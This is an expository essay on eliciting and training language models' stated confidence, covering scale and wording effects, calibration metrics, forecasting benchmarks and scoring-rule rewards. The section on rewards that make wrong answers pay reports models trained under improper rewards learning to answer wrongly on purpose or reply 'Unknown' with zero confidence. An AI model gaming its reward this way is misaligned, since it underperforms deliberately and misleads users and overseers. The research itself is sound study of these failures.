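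People round too, and we don't assume that a doctor who says "70%" has ruled out 69%. Rounding to the nearest five moves a number by at most 2.5 points. A bigger worry would be a model that writes the same few numbers regardless of what they mean on the scale. Suppose it reports 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, and still reports 95 when told that 60 means no confidence and 100 means certainty. On the second scale, 95 stands for (95 − 60) / 40 ≈ 0.88, and 90 for only 0.75.

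Dai and Wang found behaviour of this kind. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the reports stayed bunched near the top and became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They scored this separation relative to each model's ability at the task, with a score of 1 meaning that the reports lose no information. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3 30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's reports were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of reports were well outside the permitted range, depending on the model.

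A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for all six models and for a seventh that Dai and Wang added as a check. The gain was small, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick, and it was the same at three temperatures. But shorter scales do not help with every task. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models problems that Bayes' theorem can solve exactly and had them answer on scales ending at 13, 15 or 100. When the prompts stated the evidence in percentages, the shorter scales cut the share of responses that repeated a percentage from the prompt from 31% to under 2%, yet the average error rose by about 7 percentage points. Models may be bad at converting a probability to a scale such as 0 to 13. The two findings are compatible because Dai and Wang measured how well the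 reports rank answers, while Jhang measured how far each number was from the correct probability.

### Before or after the answer, and whose answer it is

A prompt can ask for an answer and a confidence together, or a second prompt can present the answer and ask how likely it is to be correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. DeepSeek Flash was right 91% of the time, but when asked afterwards it gave its answers an average probability of only 78%. Its ranking score was also lower than when it gave both together, 0.92 instead of 0.96. For Claude Sonnet 5, asking afterwards gave a slightly better ranking score, 0.96 instead of 0.94. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so these differences in ranking could easily be due to chance.

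In the same experiment, the researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the later question about confidence. They either rephrased it or asked for the probability that the answer was *wrong* and subtracted that from 1. The reported confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. If a hospital's software showed only answers with a confidence of at least 80%, the new wording alone would have changed the decision to show or hide an answer in 4 to 9% of cases. Random sampling is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek, which ran at a temperature of 0 here. Sonnet ran at the provider's default temperature, so some of its movement may be the ordinary difference between two runs.

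The conversation format has a larger effect. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question with one option as the proposed answer. The option appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. They did this for all four options, so many of the supposed replies were answers the model would never have given.

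Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The average difference was 16 points for the probability of the word "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for phrases from "very low" to "very high". The difference for Qwen3 30B was 46 points when it used phrases.

A small difference is defensible. A doctor who reads in her notes that she diagnosed diabetes yesterday has some reason to trust the diagnosis, because she may have noticed something she has since forgotten. A language model has less reason to trust an earlier reply that contains no reasoning. The same network produced it from the same question, so the reply adds little that the model could not work out again.

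Simply presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers asked. But these models were already overconfident, so almost any change that lowered their numbers would have narrowed the gap. The improvement does not show that the lower number is the model's credence, because the format could just as well make a model too doubtful of what a user proposes.

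The wording of an answer also affects the stated confidence when the prompt doesn't identify who wrote it. In a separate test, Kim and Kang gave models two correct names for the same thing. Where the names differed, the stated confidence was 15 points higher for the dataset's standard name, which the models used much more often. The two answers express practically the same proposition, so a credence should be about the same for both. Replacing a correct answer with a plausible wrong one lowered the confidence by only 6 points.

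The models also rated their own wrong answers 4 points higher than another model's wrong answers to the same question. This could happen even if authorship had no effect on the ratings, because a model may believe the wrong answer it gives.

### Anchors, advice and reasoning

An *anchor* is a number that someone mentions before asking for an estimate. People often move their estimates towards it even when they know it is arbitrary. Jhang tested this with factual quantities, not probabilities. The prompt mentioned a number 1.5 times too high or too low and presented it as either the output of an unrelated random-number generator or a figure from a reliable source. A sensible estimator should ignore the random number but may follow the reliable source.

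Jhang's index is 0 if the estimates ignore the anchor and 1 if they move in full proportion to it. With random numbers as anchors, the index averaged 0.95 for the small model Qwen3 8B and 0.04 for GPT-OSS-120B. The high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, so Qwen's estimates were typically more than twice as high after the high anchor as after the low one, while GPT-OSS's estimates differed by about 3%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also reacted little to random numbers.

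In another experiment, Jhang asked how likely one of two everyday options was to be better for a person. The prompt could describe an option as the current arrangement, assigned at random, or as the recommendation of an independent adviser who had studied the person's circumstances. In most cases, the advice moved the probabilities much more than the random label did. We would hope for this in a credence, because an informed person's advice is evidence. But the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a small effect of the label, and irrelevant remarks did disturb GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts in Andrews and Sarkar's study.

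Some instructions ask the model to disregard evidence it already has. Jhang told models how a situation had turned out, then asked them to estimate the probability of that outcome from the situation alone. People who know an outcome usually rate it as more predictable than they would have beforehand. Four configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, instead gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than they did without being told it. They may have overcorrected, although Jhang leaves the cause open. Whatever the cause, asking a model to disregard a test result is a poor substitute for starting a new conversation without it.

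Reasoning is harder to classify as part of the instrument or the evidence. Suppose that 60% of patients belong to a group in which 60% recover, and the rest to a group in which 25% recover, so 46% recover overall. An equivalent prompt gives the percentages of each group that do *not* recover, 40% and 75%, and still asks what percentage of all patients recover. When Jhang asked four models for immediate answers to such pairs of prompts, the answers differed by 9 points on average. When the models worked through the arithmetic first, the difference disappeared. On problems that required Bayes' theorem, their average error fell from 5.1 to 0.8 points.

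In these problems, reasoning removes an effect of wording and produces the correct number, so the later report is better. But it may not be a more faithful report of what the model "believed" before reasoning. A doctor who calculates the probability has a new credence, and her first guess could have been an honest report of her old one.

Some forms of guided reasoning can also make the numbers worse. In an exploratory experiment, Jhang had models write down a starting point, a shift due to the evidence and a final estimate. This reduced Nemotron 3.5's error on Bayesian problems from 24 to 17 points but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 16 to 25. When a question has no calculable answer, different reasoning can lead to different probabilities, as Smolin and Wilder found, and nothing in the reports shows which reasoning was best. To test the instrument, an experimenter should therefore keep the reasoning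 fixed and change only what follows it.

### Several estimates in one answer

Averaging two guesses from the same person often gives a better estimate than either guess, which suggests asking a model for several probabilities at once. Jhang's main experiment compared a single estimate with five estimates and a weight for each. In one example, a man called Tomasz hikes every weekend and keeps a list of the birds he sees, and the model has to estimate the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, practically the same as the single estimate.

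Five numbers in one reply are not independent measurements, because the network computes each later number from text that contains the earlier ones and can arrange them around a first guess. The weights also don't necessarily describe five opinions that the model would otherwise have had.

Jhang published the hypotheses and tests before collecting the main data. Of 45 tests, which also covered other questions about bias, 11 confirmed an effect in either direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had said would matter, and it was harmful. In that test, the prompt told GPT-OSS-120B that an event had happened and asked for its probability, which should be close to 100%. The average was about 11 points lower with five estimates than with one. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, five estimates brought the answer 4 points closer to 100%. Five estimates also reduced Qwen's response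 to random anchors from 0.95 to 0.34, but raised GPT-OSS's from 0.04 to 0.20.

A later experiment with four models, one of which was again Qwen3 8B, separated the request for weights from their use. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| What the prompt requested | Bayesian problems | Mixtures of two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One immediate estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| One estimate after arithmetic | 0.8 | 0.0 |
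| Several estimates without weights | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 |

Requesting weights made the Bayesian answers 2.8 points worse. When Jhang took a plain average of the same estimates instead of using the weights, the error changed by only 0.05 points. The answers got worse because the longer request changed the estimates themselves. On the mixture problems, several estimates were much better than one immediate estimate, so the best format depended on the task. Arithmetic was better than either format on both tasks.

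### When a frequency can stand for a credence

Asking the question in independent conversations keeps the estimates from influencing one another. But the frequency of an answer equals the model's credence in it only if the model answers in proportion to its credence, rather than always giving its best answer.

Some models fall between these extremes, favouring their best answer without always giving it. In a simple description of such a model, the odds of answering "Yes" are the odds of the credence raised to some power. A credence of 0.7 has odds of 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33. If the power is 3, the odds of answering "Yes" are 2.33³ ≈ 12.7, so the model answers "Yes" 12.7 / 13.7 ≈ 93% of the time.

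| Power | Frequency of "Yes" at a credence of 0.6 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 77% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A frequency of 93% could therefore come from a credence of 0.93 and a power of 1, or from a credence of 0.7 and a power of 3. We cannot tell which from the frequency alone. Lowering the temperature raises the power, and training that rewards correct answers can have a similar effect. If the power is the same for all questions, higher frequencies still go with higher credences in principle. In practice, at a power of 10, even a credence of 0.7 will usually give 20 "Yes" answers in 20 runs, so those runs usually can't distinguish it from a higher credence.

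This frequency, the share of runs that would answer "Yes", differs from both the average and the spread of repeated probability reports. Suppose the doctor asks for a percentage in five conversations and gets 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51. The reports hardly vary, but they express nearly as much doubt about diabetes as possible. If she gets 20, 20, 80 and 80 in four conversations, the average is again 50, but no report is near 50. The average estimates what the model reports on a typical run, and the spread shows how reproducible the report is.

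### Counting answers by their meaning

For open questions, the number also depends on which answers count as the same. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France 100 times and answers "Paris" 40 times, "It's Paris" 30 times, "The capital of France is Paris" 20 times and "Lyon" 10 times. The most common answer has a frequency of 40% if only identical strings count as the same, but 90% if answers are grouped by meaning.

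In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer, then counted how many replies gave each answer. This solves part of Keeling and Street's problem of getting from words to propositions, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" now count toward the same claim. But the frequencies still depend on how someone chooses to group the replies. For example, "1922" and "the early 1920s" could be counted as one answer or two.

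Liu and Cohan's method counts contradictions, so it gives high confidence to a vague sentence such as "the early 1920s", which a reply of "1922" does not contradict. A vaguer claim is more likely to be true, but an experimenter who compares two models this way may mistake one model's vagueness for certainty.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four datasets. In pretrained-only models that answered in a word or a sentence, the largest group's share of the answers was fairly close to how often that group was right. In instruction-tuned models, the two did not reliably match with any style of answer. Written reasoning broke the match even in pretrained-only models. They argue that a network can adjust how often it gives each kind of answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which group its answer will fall into. Long reasoning can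 make that prediction difficult.

There is more direct evidence that training after pretraining narrows the variety of answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research on "preference collapse", in which a model optimised for human preferences concentrates probability on the favoured answer and leaves little for alternatives that might be correct. This could also help explain why GPT-4o always gave the more likely answer in Jang and colleagues' experiment. A poorer match with accuracy does not by itself show how much variety has been lost, so a more detailed test would sample answers to the same questions before and after each stage of training and count the groups of answers.

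Repeated answers can lose variety without affecting the stated probability. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia experiment, the researchers drew three more answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the original. This agreement had a ranking score of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for the confidence stated with the answer. Agreement among three extra answers can take only four values, so more runs might have narrowed the gap. Still, both models' stated confidence showed differences that their repeated answers mostly did not.

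### What averaging removes

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from run to run, so it matters what the experimenter varies. Suppose a model's reports vary with a standard deviation of 8 points from random token sampling and 6 points from the choice of wording. A single report then has a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10 points. If the experimenter asks 16 times in the same words, the standard deviation of the average is √(8²/16 + 6²) ≈ 6.3 points, because every report contains the same wording error. If she uses 16 independently chosen wordings, it falls to 10/√16 = 2.5 points.

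Repeated answers can also share factual errors. Meyer and colleagues found that all three extra answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Someone who took unanimity as proof would have accepted these mistakes, which included a false claim about the origin of the ambulance. Averaging agreement and stated confidence lowered the Brier score for DeepSeek from 0.042 to 0.040 but raised it for Sonnet from 0.049 to 0.069, and neither change was statistically reliable.

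A model that firmly believes something false should get a high credence reading every time, so the same factual error appearing in every sample doesn't make the measurement wrong. But a habit of always writing the same word produces the same unanimous answers. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence from outside the repeated question, such as whether the model relies on the claim when it gives advice.

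The table below lists the conditions an experimenter should fix and report. "Strong" means that the distortion recurred across many models or datasets, not that anyone has identified the undistorted credence.

| Condition | What it controls | Distortion seen | Remedy tested | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | Which words are a natural reply | The same answers score 0.15 or 0.73 on average | Using the prompt that produced the answer improves the ranking | Kim and Kang: strong for small open models |
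| Wording of the confidence question | How the model reads the request | Reports move by 4 to 8 points | None | Meyer and colleagues: weak, with two models and 99 questions |
| Number or phrase | How a report becomes a number | The same phrase expresses different confidence on different tasks | Supplying the exact probability leaves ordering errors | Liu and Cohan and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues: moderate |
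| Scale | Which numbers are available | Reports bunch at round numbers near the top | A scale from 0 to 20 ranks answers slightly better | Dai and Wang: moderate, for ranking only |
| Confidence with the answer or afterwards | What the model has already written | The effect differs between models | None | Meyer and colleagues: weak |
| Apparent author of the answer | Whether the model judges "its own" reply | Confidence is 16 to 27 points higher for its own | Presenting the answer as the user's lowers confidence | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues: strong for six open models |
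| Irrelevant numbers | What else might influence an estimate | Almost full effect in one small model, little in stronger ones | Five estimates help one model and harm another | Jhang: weak, descriptive comparisons |
| Reasoning first | How much the model works out | Immediate answers depend on the framing | Arithmetic removes the effect | Jhang: strong for calculations, unknown for open questions |
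| Number of estimates | Whether one reply contains one number or several | Requests for weights raise the error | Dropping the weights helps, and arithmetic helps more | Jhang: moderate, with tests planned in advance |
| Grouping of sampled answers | Which replies count as the same | Tuning and written reasoning break the match with accuracy | Grouping by meaning works in pretrained-only models | Nakkiran and colleagues: strong across sizes and families |
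| Number of runs | Random variation | All runs can repeat the same mistake | Combining agreement with stated confidence brings no reliable gain | Meyer and colleagues: weak, with 17 errors in total |

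## Whether the probabilities come true, and what training does to them

People decide whether to rely on a weather service's computer forecasts by checking how often it rained after forecasts of 70%. They don't ask whether the computer believes it will rain. We could judge language models' probabilities the same way, without asking whether the models have credences.

This view has a lot in its favour. Suppose a doctor knows that when a chatbot gives patients a 70% chance of diabetes, about 70% of them turn out to have it. She can combine this with her own judgment of how bad a missed case would be. She doesn't need a theory of the chatbot's preferences or access to its network, and she can judge clinicians, printed tables and chatbots by the same standard. A prompt or scale that shifts the probabilities matters only if it makes them match outcomes less closely.

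The view is less helpful when there is no record. If the doctor asks how likely a rare combination of drugs is to be harmful, it may be years before anyone finds out. She can only judge the answer by the chatbot's record on other questions, and whether that record applies to this one depends on what produces its probabilities.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans raised the objection in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022) that calibration could also come from imitating a calibrated person. Suppose experienced doctors give a 30% chance of diabetes to patients with certain symptoms, and 30% of these patients have it. A model that has read the doctors' notes can write "30%" and be calibrated too. But if the network has also detected something in one patient's blood results that makes diabetes nearly certain, an imitator still writes "30%". Meyer and colleagues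 likewise warn that stated confidence may reflect "learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty".

A forecaster who used the blood results would score better than the imitator only if the measure of success rewards telling patients apart. Calibration does not reward this, so someone who only wants good forecasts cannot rely on a calibration record to expose the imitator.

### Calibrated and uninformative

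The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the forecasts by probability, often into ten bins, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of its events that happened. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Suppose one bin has 60 forecasts that average 90%, and 75% of the events happen. Another has 40 forecasts that average 60%, and 55% happen. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

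A forecaster can get a perfect result without knowing anything about the individual case. If half of a set of claims are true, someone who says 50% every time has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.5² = 0.25. Another forecaster divides the claims into two equal groups and gives 80% to one group and 20% to the other. If these figures match the frequencies, the calibration error is again 0, but the Brier score is

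0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the fraction of claims that are true, and is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 here. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the forecaster's groups are from the overall frequency. It is 0 for the forecaster who always says 50%, and 0.3² = 0.09 for the one who says 80% or 20%.

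Both measures also require knowing what the number refers to. A forecaster who is 90% sure the answer is "no" should write 10 if asked for the probability of "yes", and 90 if asked for their confidence in their answer.

### Forecasts of events after training

If a model's training text includes the result of an election, the model can give the winner a 99% probability and score almost perfectly. That may be a sensible credence about a past event, but it isn't evidence that the model can forecast. Researchers avoid this problem, known as *leakage*, by using questions settled after the training text ends.

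*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test built from questions on the prediction market Kalshi. Five models each answered 300 yes-or-no questions that closed in October and November 2025. The prompt asked them to be calibrated and to give an answer and their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". Because 40% of the outcomes were "yes", a constant forecast of 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.24, and only Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

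| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 74% | 191 | 177 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 74% | 204 | 42 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 82% | 228 | 117 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 79% | 211 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 80% | 231 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

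The calibration errors probably exaggerate how badly most of the models did. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50, so it seems to have reported confidence in its own answer, while the scoring treated the number as the probability of "yes". Nel's other figures fit this explanation. When GPT-5.2 gave a number of 90 or more, the outcome was "yes" only 34% of the time, but its answer was right 72% of the time. The gap is larger for DeepSeek (31% "yes", 85% right) and smaller for Kimi and Qwen.

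The average confidence in the table avoids this problem, because it counts both 20 and 80 as a confidence of 80%. It exceeded accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points, so all five models were overconfident, but by less than the calibration errors suggest. Nel also concludes that long reasoning makes calibration worse, but that conclusion relies heavily on GPT-5.2's score, and the test did not include the same model with less reasoning.

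In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) ran a larger test and avoided the ambiguity by asking only for a probability. They gave four Claude models and two older Qwen models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information. On questions settled on or after 30 June 2025, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better). These were 11 to 15% lower than the 0.216 scored by a constant forecast equal to the share of "yes" outcomes. That comparison is somewhat demanding because nobody could have known the exact share in advance. The larger Qwen model did about as well as the constant forecast, and the smaller one did worse.

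Newer Claude models were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions. The subject of the questions mattered more than how new the model was. Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sport.

Leakage is still possible in this test because, according to the dates Li and colleagues list, the training text of three of the four Claude models extended past 30 June 2025. The fourth, Opus 4.1, had the best score, and all four models did slightly worse on questions settled before 2025, whose answers they could have read. Leakage therefore does not seem to have helped much, although the earlier questions may have been harder. All the models in both tests now have successors, and a model that can search the news might do considerably better.

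### Confidence in an answer and readiness to stand by it

A model's stated confidence can predict what it will do even when it is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, without telling them about the next step. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know".

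The ranking score measures how well confidence predicts an outcome, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher at predicting whether the model would give or withhold an answer than at predicting whether the answer was correct. Answer-token probabilities predicted the two about equally well. Stated confidence still separated right from wrong answers better than chance, and the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

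Such a gap can be harmless. If a model withholds every answer in which its confidence is below 60%, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, but even an ideal forecaster cannot predict which of the answers given 70% will be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that the token probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median ranking score of 0.64 when the models chose their confidence from a list of phrases, compared with 0.49 for correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer.

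An ordinary belief that is partly wrong could produce the same pattern. Suppose a doctor has misleading hunches about some of her patients. A hunch that a patient has diabetes raises both her stated probability and her willingness to treat, even though the patient is no more likely to have the disease. If we remove the part of her stated probabilities that reflects good evidence, the hunches remain, and they predict whom she treats but not who is ill.

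Kumaran also used a probe to read Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after it had answered, before any mention of a decision. The probe predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with a ranking score of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66. Kumaran then took a pattern specific to stated confidence, removed the part shared with token probabilities, and added the rest to the model's activity. This changed how often the model withheld its answer.

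The number is a better guide to the model's next step than to the truth, which is a problem for someone who only wants forecasts. An interpretationist can partly welcome this, because a credence is supposed to guide action. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even when it matches the truth poorly.

### From exam questions to trained reasoning

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true or false and used the probability they gave to "true" as a measure of confidence. Larger models were better calibrated on factual questions. In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state, in words or numbers, a confidence that matched how often its answers had been correct.

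Training after pretraining then turned out to damage calibration. The best-known source for this is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which Damani, Puri and colleagues cite in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) as evidence that standard reward training often erodes calibration. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of models trained on human preferences was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

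Since then, developers have begun to train models to reason at length before answering, typically with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Token probabilities are less useful for these models because the reasoning has usually stated the answer already, which makes the answer's tokens nearly certain even if the reasoning was shaky. Asking the model for its confidence does not solve the problem either, since this reward does not discourage it from writing "100%" after every answer.

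Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang blame this kind of grading for many confident falsehoods, in work that appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, describe the alternative in that work, a quiz that announces a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

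*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

A program could also draw the threshold at random, like the price of the diabetes tickets, and submit the answer only if the model's stated confidence *q* is above it. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over these thresholds always yields a proper scoring rule. If the chance of drawing a threshold near *t* is proportional to 1 − *t*, the average score is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is Brier's rule with one point added for a right answer.

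### Brier's rule as the reward

Damani and colleagues used exactly this reward. Writing *z* = 1 for a right answer and *z* = 0 for a wrong one, it is

*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 with a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.01 with a confidence of 0.1. For an answer that is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

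The best report is therefore *q* = *p*, which leaves *p*², and the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

The experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had only been pretrained. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. The training algorithm compared several replies to each question and made the ones with higher rewards more likely.

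The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers gave the model eight paragraphs per question, including both, one or neither of the necessary two, so that it often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets, covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

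| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Ranking score | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error on the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With a reward for correctness only, 37% of the answers were wrong and the calibration error was also 0.37, as we would expect if the model gave a probability near 100% for every answer. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point.

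As the worked example above suggests, most of the improvement in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 could come from the model learning how often it is right on average, and a smaller part from learning which answers to doubt. A model that was right 62% of the time and always wrote "62%" would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.24, only a little worse than the trained model's 0.21.

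The trained model learned something about which answers to doubt, since its ranking score was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other sets. The written analysis of uncertainty reduced calibration error less than the reward did. Without the analysis, the trained model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. Prompting the model rewarded only for correctness to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

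Training also made the model's confidences more coherent. When the trained model gave several different answers to the same HotpotQA question, its average confidences in those answers added up to about 1. On other subjects, they often added up to more than 1.

How well the skill transfers depends on the training questions and the model. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the method by training the same Qwen model on mathematics problems and testing it on six sets of other questions. The calibration error was 0.20, compared with 0.50 after training for correctness only. But the ranking score was 0.54, so the model had mostly learned to be less confident in general and could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With the newer Qwen3 8B, the error was similar and the ranking score was 0.66.

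Lee and Lee propose a reward that also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. After a right answer, it also penalizes the squared difference between that confidence and the model's confidence in its answer. After a wrong answer, it also penalizes the square of the confidence in the reasoning. This reduced the older model's error on other subjects further, to 0.16, but left its ranking score at 0.54.

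The combined reward is not proper. If both added penalties have a weight of 1, the best confidence to state for an answer that is right with probability *p* is

*p* / (1 + *p*(1 − *p*))

For a probability of 0.7, this is 0.58. The reward therefore favours understatement. That can improve calibration in a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, but it is a bad way to find out what the model believes.

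### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

Small changes to the reward can lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest report has an expected reward of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, has a reward of 0, so the model scores higher on hard questions by giving one. If the logarithmic rule replaces the doubled Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever *p* is below about 0.65.

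Tan and colleagues found this behaviour when they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. Its accuracy on the hardest questions was 21% after training for correctness only, 20% with Damani and colleagues' reward, 10% with the doubled penalty and 2% with the logarithmic rule. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Training on the Brier penalty alone left almost no right answers on any set. But the doubled penalty did little harm on one set of mathematics problems, so models do not always learn to exploit the loophole.

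Different rewards can train models to report different probabilities, even when none of the rewards has a loophole. A strictly proper rule can penalize a probability that is too high less than one that is too low by the same amount. Tan and colleagues compared a range of such rules. In most of their experiments, models trained with rules that penalized overstatement less ended up more overconfident than models trained with rules that penalized understatement less.

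### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Developers can also correct a model's reported probabilities without changing the model. They collect past reports with known outcomes and fit a formula that converts new reports into better calibrated ones. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a constant. For example, dividing by 2 turns a report of 95% into 81%. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant to the log-odds, and *isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases. Nel recommends such a correction before anyone uses a model's confidence to make decisions.

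These formulas keep the reports in the same order, except that isotonic regression can create ties. They cannot separate two patients who received the same number, which is why recalibration did not help the models Yamin and colleagues studied pass the test of their reports against their choices. A formula fitted to one subject may also fail on another.

A more powerful method is to train a second network to judge whether the first network's answers are right. Damani and colleagues trained one for the correctness-only model, and its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on the other sets. In Lee and Lee's comparison, a separate estimator had a ranking score of 0.72 on mathematics, compared with 0.58 for the Qwen2.5 model trained with Brier's rule. On other subjects, the estimator scored 0.51, which is barely better than guessing.

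The second network's output is clearly not the first network's report. It is harder to tell whether a correction formula recovers the model's own estimate or replaces it. Suppose the formula turns 90% into 70% because 70% of the patients the model rated at 90% had diabetes. If the model's treatment advice already fitted a probability of 70%, the formula has corrected a misleading report. If the advice fitted 90%, the report matched the model's estimate, which was too high, and the formula has replaced that estimate with a better one.

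### Does training reveal a credence?

Training a model with a scoring rule might teach it to report a credence it already had, to form a better one, or to produce numbers that score well but have little to do with the rest of its behaviour.

The best evidence that training reveals something comes from *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026). They used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, which gives 2*q* − *q*² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy hardly changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

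Guo and colleagues then examined the network at the point where it writes its confidence. Before training, its activity there led to high confidence whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, wrong answers led to low confidence more often, although the network's internal representations had changed little overall. They conclude that training sharpened an existing structure. In a separate experiment, they trained the model to write a warning during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. This changed the later layers much more, which looks more like learning something new.

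However, by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, information about which answers are unreliable is a credence only if it also guides what the model does. Tan and colleagues' comparison of rewards is another difficulty for the idea that training only removes an obstacle to honest reporting. If that were all training did, every strictly proper scoring rule should produce the same number. In their experiment, the bias in the final reports came partly from the choice of rule, though the models may not have trained for long enough.

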